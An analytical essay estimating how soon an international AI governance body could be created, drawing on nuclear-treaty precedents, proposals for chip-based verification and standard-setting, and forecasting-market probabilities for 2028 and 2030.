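In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single institution had faded by March 2024 because the problems seemed too varied and the politics too difficult for one body. The Norwegian–Finnish declaration revived the search in September 2026.

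The debate over an "IAEA for AI" is mostly about whether such a body would work, but it also matters for forecasting how long one would take to create. The nuclear timelines are a useful guide only if AI resembles nuclear technology in the ways that made those negotiations fast or slow.

### The nuclear comparison

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by Chatham House, a British policy institute, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued against comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do, they wrote, but in 2023 there was no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. A bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. AI is mostly software with many ordinary uses, and some developers publish their models for anyone to copy. They concluded that IAEA-style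 safeguards would fail, and preferred an agency modelled on the IPCC or a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its radio rules.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found similar objections in the literature, as well as others based on the large role of private companies and the speed and uncertainty of AI development. But she argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because researchers can draw on it for concepts to describe rivalry, warnings from plans that failed, and a reminder that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of a powerful technology.

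This is a good argument for studying nuclear history, but it does not justify applying its timelines to AI. Someone who expects an AI agency to take 44 months because the IAEA did is assuming that the two negotiations would be alike.

### Does a body need a catastrophe first?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 weakened the claim that dangerous AI behaviour is hypothetical, but it did not cause mass harm. Several analysts expect governments to wait for something worse. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warned in March that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis. The political analyst Ian Bremmer predicts in GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) that a major crisis will probably come before any meaningful response.

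Leicht takes this argument furthest in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He thinks states will almost never agree on limits before a danger appears, and will instead rush into narrow deals afterwards. His examples include the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The race to build warships had continued for four years after the First World War, and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

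The dated cases only partly support him. The IAEA was created twelve years after Hiroshima, and governments still cannot sign the pandemic agreement almost seven years after the COVID-19 emergency began. The Iran deal was also slow, even though the IAEA already had inspectors. According to Wasil and colleagues, an Iranian opposition group exposed the secret programme in 2002, and the deal came thirteen years later. The United States withdrew from it in 2018.

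States have also reached agreements without a disaster. They signed the first ozone convention two months before scientists reported the ozone loss over Antarctica, and no accident preceded SALT I. A catastrophe would probably make governments more willing to open talks on AI, but it would not settle what each of them gives up. The 1963 test ban, the best precedent for a fast response to a crisis, built on years of earlier talks. Leicht wants experts to prepare short, modular proposals that leaders could adopt at a crisis summit, and this advice fits the 1963 case well.

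### What inspectors could count

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers inspection more feasible than Afina and Lewis do, because he would monitor hardware. Training a frontier model requires a huge data centre full of advanced chips, so a regulator could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply.

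His plan starts with national rules. A company would notify its government before any training run above a set amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Auditors would receive anonymized reports on how large data centres use their chips. They could also send cryptographic challenges, which are small test problems, to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. Later, inspectors could look for tampering and compare their findings with the usage reports.

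An International AI Agency would then check that countries applied such rules. It would grow out of the network of national safety institutes, begin by testing models, and try out data centre inspections only in its last phase. A separate agreement would create a registry of advanced chips and deny new ones to countries without certified regulation. Belfield wrote that the institutions might take "years or decades".

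He and Afina and Lewis are partly describing different stages of AI development. Training a model requires chips that inspectors can count, so a limit on training resembles the nuclear case. A finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, so a ban on possessing certain models would be closer to the BWC, which still has no inspectorate.

Even counting chips may become less useful. Belfield concedes that his plan depends on frontier models continuing to need more computing power. Better algorithms, or training spread across many smaller sites, would make dangerous work harder to find. This matters especially for the most restrictive proposals, which would postpone superintelligence until states could develop it safely, because inspectors would have to keep up with research into doing more with fewer chips, possibly for decades.

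### Verification and the length of talks

Satellites could probably find a five-gigawatt data centre, and SALT I shows that rivals can agree within 30 months on limits they can check from outside. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The American consultants of 1946 had the same problem with uranium mines, and proposed that an international authority own them. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) think governments should reconsider that idea for AI, since an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, though it might weaken national sovereignty. They think it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly would be more feasible than inspection or a non-proliferation system. Governments were unwilling to accept a monopoly in 1946, when far fewer private companies had a stake in the technology.

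AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* treats politics as the main obstacle. It argues that inspectors could work beside staff at laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware, which would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. That is plausible at sites that inspectors know about and can enter freely, but Iraq did some of its secret nuclear work at a research centre that IAEA inspectors were already visiting.

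Wasil and colleagues drew lessons for AI from five cases: the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the BWC. Their first lesson is that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification, because AI could be so strategically valuable. If they are right, an AI agreement would be slow to create, like the CWC, rather than quicker, like the BWC, which left out inspection.

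AI inspections might also reveal more than earlier ones. Under the first START treaty, foreign inspectors stayed at certain missile sites around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a forbidden item, much of which they could do from the gate. Leicht points out that AI inspectors might need access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or to the methods used in training. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model. But Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more openness if they think the risk is greater, so verification could become easier to negotiate as fear of AI grows.

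Governments could shorten the wait by practising verification before they sign a treaty, as they did with trial inspections for the CWC and exchanges of earthquake data for the test ban. Two countries could test chip audits at their own data centres without a treaty. This would not remove the political obstacles, but inspectors would have methods ready if leaders changed their minds.

### Rivalry and American opposition

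Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. In June, he saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the two governments. After the governments' September summit, Bremmer similarly concluded that neither was willing to slow down, though they had discussed a channel for AI.

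The IAEA, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and SALT I show that rivalry alone does not prevent an agreement. But none of them put foreign inspectors into the superpowers' own military sites, and the Soviet Union did not accept such inspections until the late 1980s. Rivalry is therefore a stronger reason to expect an AI inspectorate to be slow than to expect all cooperation on AI to be slow.

The balance of power matters too. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw an advantage in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in the Korea Times, says the US has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China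 15 per cent and the EU about 5 per cent. On those rough figures, a freeze on computing capacity would seem to China designed to preserve American dominance, much as the Baruch Plan did to the Soviet Union. Chinese officials may not feel so far behind, since they told Bremmer they were leading the race with cheaper technology, but a government that believes it is winning also has little reason to stop.

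Having just two leading countries in AI would help only if both wanted an agreement, as Argentina and Brazil did when they created ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency. With so few leaders, one country's refusal also matters more. The IAEA's founders could have gone ahead without the Soviet Union, but an inspectorate for frontier AI that excluded the United States would miss most of the companies it was meant to inspect.

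Leicht doubts that Washington would join. He argues that if American leaders wanted stricter AI rules, they could impose most of them at home without asking other countries for anything. He wrote before the breaches of 2026, and his argument is weaker where the danger comes from abroad. American law cannot stop a Chinese model from attacking an American hospital, and the incident channel agreed in September suggests that Washington sees some need for cooperation.

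Competition for influence could also lead the United States to join an international AI body. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that if Washington stays out of international talks, Chinese standards will spread and American companies will face higher costs abroad. A similar concern helped persuade Washington to join the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, but joining that forum required little of it. Washington rejected the more demanding BWC protocol, which would have opened American laboratories to inspectors.

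### Companies that ask for rules

Some AI companies have asked governments to regulate them. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes proposals that the heads of the three leading American developers published in June and July 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted mandatory outside testing of every model above a computing threshold, fines based on revenue, and legal authority to block releases. His model was the American aviation regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers. These two plans rely on American institutions, so they do not show that the companies would admit foreign inspectors.

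The companies' statements have required little of them so far. In September several of them signed a White House accord on independent evaluators and oversight by company boards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the accord does not compel them to adopt these safeguards, and argues that no voluntary pledge will slow them while they gain more from racing ahead than from safety.

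Industry support has probably helped before, as Du Pont's did with the Montreal Protocol. But Du Pont could expect to sell substitutes, whereas an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor. The chemical industry is a less encouraging precedent, because governments took more than six years to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention after companies joined the talks. AI companies could probably speed up the process most by opening their sites to trial inspections.

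### Can talks keep up with the technology?

Another reason Leicht expects failure is that AI will change while diplomats negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about product safety. When AI became politically important, ministers took over from the officials who had made the early compromises, reopened the text and almost let it fail. International talks that began with deepfakes or jobs could run into the same trouble if governments later came to see AI mainly as a weapon.

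This would slow a detailed treaty more than a general one. An AI treaty could state a broad duty, as the BWC and the CWC do, and let a technical body revise the thresholds without new ratification. But governments would have to trust that body, and revision can be slow even in an established organization. The IAEA took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to approve its stronger inspection agreement.

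The speed of AI may also make governments act faster. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD chief of staff, argues that governments can act quickly when they focus on what a new body has to do. It cites the International Energy Agency, founded after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force. It also describes how the 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States. Informal deals are quick to make partly because members can leave easily.

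### Trager's standard-setting body

In a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December 2026, Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposes a standard-setting organization without inspectors. Trager (2026) argues that states could create it within months, although he accepts that China and the United States are very unlikely to agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI any time soon.

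The organization would write safety standards, and its members would put them into national law. A standard might forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. Others could require companies to accept monitoring and outside safety tests, or allow AI systems to build their successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop them. Trager wants the organization to revise its standards soon after new incidents. He points out that the Financial Action Task Force adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

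The organization would assess governments, while national regulators would oversee companies. For example, its staff could read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents, without visiting the companies in California. They would also receive data from the companies that supply computing power and, under separate agreements, information from leading developers. The organization would certify countries that met its standards and publicly identify those that did not.

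Its members would enforce the standards through trade. They could refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains ran through badly regulated countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips. Germany could withhold optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan chipmaking materials.

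*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed an organization that would certify countries instead of companies. The proposal borrowed features from ICAO, the Financial Action Task Force and the International Maritime Organization, which sets rules for shipping. Trager now treats the plan as more urgent and presents it as something governments could carry out at once.

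Trager gives two main reasons for thinking the organization is within reach. Leaders or ministers could found it by declaration, so states would not have to ratify a treaty. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Trager also expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. That should be easier because there would be no foreign inspectors.

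The G20 meeting in Manchester in November 2027 may be a suitable summit for founding an AI standard-setter. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a global AI agreement ready for it, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. A body founded there could perhaps issue its first standards within a year, as the Financial Action Task Force did. But both the task force and ICAO took far longer to develop ways to check governments or put pressure on them.

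Trager's trade sanctions also depend on countries that may be unwilling to use them against Washington. In November 2026 South Korea and Japan were among ten countries that signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and officials expected Germany and the Netherlands to follow, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. These governments are cooperating with the United States to keep technology from hostile actors, and many observers see China as the target. Cutting off American companies would be a considerable risk for them. China already faces restrictions on advanced chips, so threatening more would have less effect, but offering to lift some could be a strong incentive for it to join.

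PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes another option, a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members require safety tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets. This could influence American companies even if their government stayed out. As with the ban on unsafe airlines, however, the requirement would apply only to companies that wanted access to those markets. It would not cover military systems or models that a developer used only internally.

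The proposals differ so much in what the new body would do that they have very different precedents.

| Proposed body | What it would examine | Closest precedent | Time the precedent took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel (Afina and Lewis) | Evidence about AI and its risks | IPCC | 17 months from formal request to first meeting |
| Standard-setter (Trager) | National laws and regulators | Financial Action Task Force | 9 months to first standards, almost 11 years to first general list |
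| Inspectorate (Belfield) | Chips, data centres and training runs | IAEA | 44 months to entry into force, more than 8 years to first inspection |
| International monopoly (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Work under its own control | Atomic Development Authority | States never created it |

AI already has a scientific panel, which took as long to set up as the IPCC. A standard-setter could start almost as quickly if the leading governments agreed to it, but Trager's estimate of "within months" does not include the time needed to get that agreement. An inspectorate would probably take at least as long as the IAEA did. Chips are easier to count than germs, but AI inspectors would have to enter the leading powers' most valuable sites from the start, whereas the IAEA began with small research reactors in other countries.

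## Estimates for an AI body by 2028 or 2030

In 2023, Guest estimated that a signed AI agreement would take four years, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight years. His estimate is a good starting point because he published the past cases behind it and the weight he gave to each. The agreement he had in mind, which he called CHARTS, would include the United States and China and would regulate the training of AI models to prevent catastrophes from systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

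The four years start at what Guest calls a "risk awareness moment", the point after which people worry enough about extreme risks from AI to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. He thought CHARTS would need such a moment among political elites, and probably the public too, in at least one of the two countries. One worried country might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for joining.

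### Where the four years come from

Guest began with a weighted average of five classes of past agreements. The last two use Simonelli's data.

| Class | Weight | Mean years | Weight × mean | What he timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American–Soviet and American–Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 | Formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 | Formal talks to signature |
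| IAEA safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 | Joining the NPT to entry into force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 | First written proposal to signature |

The fourth column adds up to 4.54 years, which Guest rounds to 4.5. The safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but account for about 41 per cent of the total. Removing them and scaling the other weights up to 100 per cent lowers the average to about 3.3 years.

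There are reasons to leave these agreements out. They were made with an agency that already existed, and Guest timed them to entry into force but timed the other classes to signature. His timing also omits the bargaining that West Germany and Japan did before they ratified the NPT. But this is the only class in which every agreement is about inspection, and CHARTS would need intrusive verification. Dropping the class shortens the estimate partly by ignoring verification, the hardest issue negotiators would have to settle.

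The other durations are also measured from different starting points. Simonelli counts from the first proposal, while the two nuclear classes are counted from the start of formal talks. Talks usually begin well after the first proposal, so the nuclear classes would probably look slower by Simonelli's measure. For the NPT, the choice of starting point changes the duration by almost seven years. The classes also overlap, because the great-power security agreements are a subset of the multilateral ones. Guest acknowledges that this makes the spread of durations look smaller than it is.

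A larger problem is that all five classes include only agreements that states concluded. Guest looked for data on what share of proposed agreements succeed and found none. His four-year figure therefore applies only to agreements that succeed, and estimating the chance of success requires other evidence.

He shortened the estimate from 4.5 to 4 years mainly because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than usual. But he also thought governments might wait to learn which safety measures work before committing themselves.

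Four cases offer a rough check on the time from alarm to signature. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, governments took nine months to sign the limited test ban and 52 months to sign the Latin American treaty. They took more than eleven years after Hiroshima to sign the IAEA's statute, and the pandemic agreement is still not open for signature after almost seven. Four years is a reasonable middle figure. But the test ban and the IAEA's statute fall outside Guest's interval of two to eight years, so the interval is probably too narrow.

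### The chance that serious talks begin

Guest separately estimated a chance of about 40 per cent that the United States and China would negotiate seriously for CHARTS. He assumed that elites and the public in both countries had already had a risk awareness moment, and that people worried about long-term AI risk campaigned hard for the agreement.

He reached the figure by multiplying two probabilities. He gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would informally agree on the deal they wanted. By then most people would accept that the danger was serious, but the allies might doubt that China would comply, or might not want limits on their own AI work. If they did agree, he put the chance of serious talks with China at 70 per cent, since the two sides might still fail to agree on verification. The product is 42 per cent, which he rounded down.

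Both numbers are judgements, and Guest says he had no good reference class for either. He is also not quite consistent about what the 40 per cent covers. In his summary, it covers talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first, but in a note he says he is not forecasting success. Multiplying the 40 per cent by the four-year curve assumes that serious talks always succeed eventually. Three of the ten past attempts to create inspectorates failed outright, so the results below are probably somewhat too high.

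### A worked example

Suppose that concern in both countries is high enough in January 2027. Guest imagined a roughly lognormal curve, meaning that the logarithm of the duration follows a normal distribution. For a median of four years and a 90 per cent interval of two to eight, the chance of signature within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((ln t − ln 4) / σ), where σ = ln 2 / 1.645 ≈ 0.42

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 per cent in each tail. By the end of 2028 two years will have passed, which is the bottom of the interval, so the chance is 5 per cent. By the end of 2030 four years will have passed, and the chance is 50 per cent. Multiplying these by the 40 per cent chance of serious talks gives 2 and 20 per cent.

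The next table varies the assumptions.

| Start of sufficient concern | Curve | By end of 2028, if talks are serious | By end of 2030, if talks are serious | By end of 2028, with the 40% factor | By end of 2030, with the 40% factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Median 4 years | 13% | 61% | 5% | 24% |
| January 2027 | Median 4 years | 5% | 50% | 2% | 20% |
| January 2027 | Median 3.3 years, same σ | 12% | 68% | 5% | 27% |
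| January 2027 | Median 4 years, interval 1 to 16 | 21% | 50% | 8% | 20% |
| January 2028 | Median 4 years | Below 0.1% | 25% | Below 0.1% | 10% |

The 2028 estimates depend heavily on the width of the interval because they come from the fast end of the curve. For 2030, the start date matters more, and a one-year delay halves the probability.

The first row uses the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 as the risk awareness moment, which is hard to defend because American elites were still divided that November. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned about losing control of superintelligence, and that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but added that it needed watching.

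The current talks are also much narrower than CHARTS. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the planned American–Chinese mechanism for AI emergencies was not yet working in mid-November, and that senior officials had mostly contacted each other directly instead. A hotline could lead to talks about training limits, but neither government has proposed any.

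A complete forecast would therefore also include the chance that concern becomes high enough in time. If the chance of that happening by January 2027 were 50 per cent, the 20 per cent estimate for the end of 2030 would fall to 10 per cent, plus a little in case concern rises later.

### From a signed agreement to a working body

Signing the CHARTS agreement would not by itself create an organization. Guest gave a 70 per cent chance that, within six months of signature, it would be in force or governments would mostly be following it informally. Of the six inspectorate treaties signed so far, only the one between Argentina and Brazil entered into force that quickly. Frightened governments could probably stop a training run before a treaty obliged them to, but inspectors would still need staff, methods and permission to enter sites.

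Judging by past cases, the probability of creating an AI body by 2028 or 2030 depends on the kind of body. The table assumes that governments begin a serious attempt in January 2027. Its last three rows are based on the ten attempts to create an inspectorate, including those that failed.

| What has to exist | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal body with agreed rules or a first meeting | 67% | 83% |
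| Inspectorate treaty, signed | 10% | 40% |
| Inspectorate treaty, in force | 0% | 20% |
| Inspectorate carrying out inspections | 0% | 10% |

The first row counts the four export-control groups, the Financial Action Task Force and the Financial Stability Board. Four of the six started within two years and five within four. These percentages are upper limits because the list leaves out groups that governments proposed and then abandoned. The zeros are also uncertain, since with no successes in ten attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 31 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

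Counting from the Norwegian–Finnish declaration of September 2026 would not change the inspectorate figures, because none of the ten attempts passed a milestone in the extra three months. But it would treat the declaration as the start of a serious attempt, which is generous because the United States and China did not sign it. If there is a 40 per cent chance that those two governments open such an attempt in January 2027, the chance of a treaty in force by the end of 2030 falls from 20 to 8 per cent.

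### What forecasters expect

On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, probabilities for an AI body range from about one in twenty to about one in two, depending on the question. On 4 June 2026, forecasters gave a 49 per cent chance that a new international organization focused on AI safety would be established before 2029. At least three G7 countries must participate for it to count, but it does not need China, a treaty or inspectors. The 49 per cent figure comes from a list of related forecasts beside another Metaculus question, *Will top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit make…*.

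That forecast has changed over time. It was 46.4 per cent in September 2025, when *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025), a Metaculus question about the forecast itself, resolved no. Metaculus also shows a figure of 35 per cent from 86 forecasters, which probably predates June 2026, since 90 people had taken part by then.

A second question, Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight of transformative* (2023), is whether an agency "like IAEA" to oversee transformative AI will be established before 2030. The forecast was 50 per cent in February 2025, with a range of 20 to 65 per cent, and had fallen to 42 per cent by June 2026. That is still high, given that only one of the ten past inspectorates, Euratom, had a treaty in force within three years. Some forecasters may expect an agency without inspectors to count.

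Forecasters have become more doubtful about an American–Chinese treaty to control or monitor AI development. In January 2025 Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be* gave a 35 per cent chance of both countries signing one before 2030. In October 2025 Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a 26 per cent chance of both signing and a 16 per cent chance of both being party to such a treaty. By June 2026 the forecast for what appears to be the signature question had dropped to 12 per cent. With 19 to 31 forecasters, a ten-point change means little, though the direction is consistent.

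Limits on AI itself look even less likely. On the same day in June, Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* listed a 9 per cent chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. A treaty limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like breadth, had a 5 per cent chance before 2030. The agreement may be rated more likely, despite its earlier deadline, because it does not have to be a treaty.

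The 5 per cent estimate is compatible with Guest's numbers. "Before 2030" means by the end of 2029, three years after the start in the worked example. At three years, the curve gives 25 per cent, which falls to 10 per cent after allowing for serious talks. An even chance of sufficient concern by January 2027 would halve that to 5 per cent.

The highest figure comes from Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts with play money. In December 2025, twenty traders on *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force* put the chance of this happening by 30 May 2027 at 64 per cent. The deadline was set four years after a prominent public letter on AI safety, to test whether the letter would matter as much as Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech.

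The market's terms are loose. Neither the United States nor China has to join. At least two authoritative news sources must report that the body has come into legal force, and at least two must liken it to the IAEA after one state has ratified it. Sources that say it is unlike the IAEA do not count against it. The rules require some of the reports by May 2023, presumably a mistake for 2027. Even with such loose terms, 64 per cent now looks much too high. Governments have less than six months left and no treaty text, and the IAEA's statute took nine months just to go from signature to entry into force.

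Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has stricter terms, a later deadline and a lower probability. It requires a publicly announced halt or ban above some threshold, with serious enforcement, by the end of 2033. Nine traders gave this a 23 per cent chance in March 2026.

| Question | Deadline | Probability | Participants | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
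| AI watchdog in force, likened to the IAEA (*Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force*) | 30 May 2027 | 64% | 20 | December 2025 |
| New AI safety organization with three G7 countries (Metaculus) | End of 2028 | 49% | 90 | June 2026 |
| IAEA-like agency for transformative AI (Metaculus) | End of 2029 | 42% | 86 | June 2026 |
| Enforced moratorium on frontier AGI development (Manifold) | End of 2033 | 23% | 9 | March 2026 |
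| American–Chinese AI treaty (Metaculus) | End of 2029 | 12% | 31 | June 2026 |
| American–Chinese agreement limiting frontier AI (Metaculus) | End of 2028 | 9% | 144 | June 2026 |
| American–Chinese treaty limiting AGI (Metaculus) | End of 2029 | 5% | 110 | June 2026 |

All these readings predate the Hugging Face breach and the September declaration. Forecasters may have raised some of them since.

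### Why a loose definition raises the probability

Adding a condition to a forecast never raises its probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60 per cent chance that governments found some new international AI group by a given date. If half of such groups would have their own staff, the chance of a staffed body is 30 per cent. If a third of those would include both the United States and China, the chance falls to 10 per cent, and if a fifth of those could inspect anything, it falls to 2 per cent. Two people who agree on all these numbers could still give forecasts of 60 and 2 per cent for "an AI body" because they define the term differently.

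Recent events show how much the wording of a forecast question matters. Three G7 members, the United States, Britain and Japan, signed the November declaration on AI supply chains. VOA reports that all ten signatories belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative launched in December 2025. A forecaster who counted any new multinational AI group could call that a success. It would not count for a question about AI safety, because its purpose is to protect technology and infrastructure from theft, smuggling and attack.

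China's World AI Cooperation Organization is another doubtful case. Mills reported its launch in July 2026, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* still called it "proposed" that August. Even a fully staffed organization would not count for the G7 question if G7 countries stayed out.

The institution that Norway and Finland want could also fail to qualify. Only three G7 countries, Germany, Japan and Canada, signed their declaration, so a body founded only by its signatories would need all three to join.

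### Setting the dates against AI progress

A treaty signed in 2030 is useful only if the danger it deals with has not already arrived. A follow-up to Guest's study estimated a chance of 40 per cent or more that CHARTS could be carried out before the agreement stopped being useful.

The study put the chance that a risk awareness moment among elites was already under way in 2023 at 44 per cent in the United States and slightly more than half in China. If none was under way, it estimated a 60 per cent chance of one by 2026. It used Guest's figure of four years for the negotiation, although the study's first guess was only one or two, and added six to twelve months to put oversight into practice. Its deadline was based on a review of forecasts with a median of 2045 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Most current forecasts of advanced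 AI are much earlier, so the 40 per cent estimate now looks too optimistic.

On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first "weakly general" AI system was 3 September 2027. For the first general AI system, a more demanding milestone, it was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,900 people had forecast the second date. Four months earlier, the medians were June 2028 and February 2033. The forecast for general AI had therefore moved 27 months earlier, which would leave governments less time to create an international body.

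The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April.

In one of the group's methods, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles programmers' speed, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. He assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives an automated coder in spring 2028. The weak point is the estimate of today's speed-up, which draws partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.2 times as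 fast, near the top of the range in a study the group cites, the same calculation gives spring 2029.

The group also compared events with its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that progress had run at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted speed. At 75 per cent of that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, is more cautious and gives a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

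The table applies Guest's curve to several of these dates, again starting in January 2027.

| Possible deadline | Date | Agreement signed by then, if talks are serious | With the 40% factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus median | September 2027 | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Automated coder at 60% of the scenario's pace, AI Futures Project | Early 2028 | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| General AI, Metaculus median | November 2030 | 46% | 19% |
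| Automated coder 80% likely by then, Halstead | January 2035 | 95% | 38% |
| General AI, end of the Metaculus range | October 2036 | 98% | 39% |

If the fast forecasts are right, governments have almost no chance of signing a CHARTS-like agreement before AI takes over most programming, even if they become alarmed next month. The slow forecasts probably leave enough time to negotiate, and the main obstacle is then the 60 per cent chance that serious talks never start. These figures cover only the time to signature, so an inspectorate would take longer.

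The deadline and the start date are also linked. Faster AI progress leaves less time for talks, but it might also cause the incidents that make governments start them. A partial agreement that slowed AI development would give negotiators more time to reach a fuller one.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* relies on this last effect. In its scenario, which the group recommends rather than predicts, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) calls the proposal a "verified slowdown". Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

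Such a deal might not create a new organization. Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. A forecaster asked whether an international AI agency will exist might then have to answer no, even though the two governments had agreed to the limits that most advocates of an agency want.
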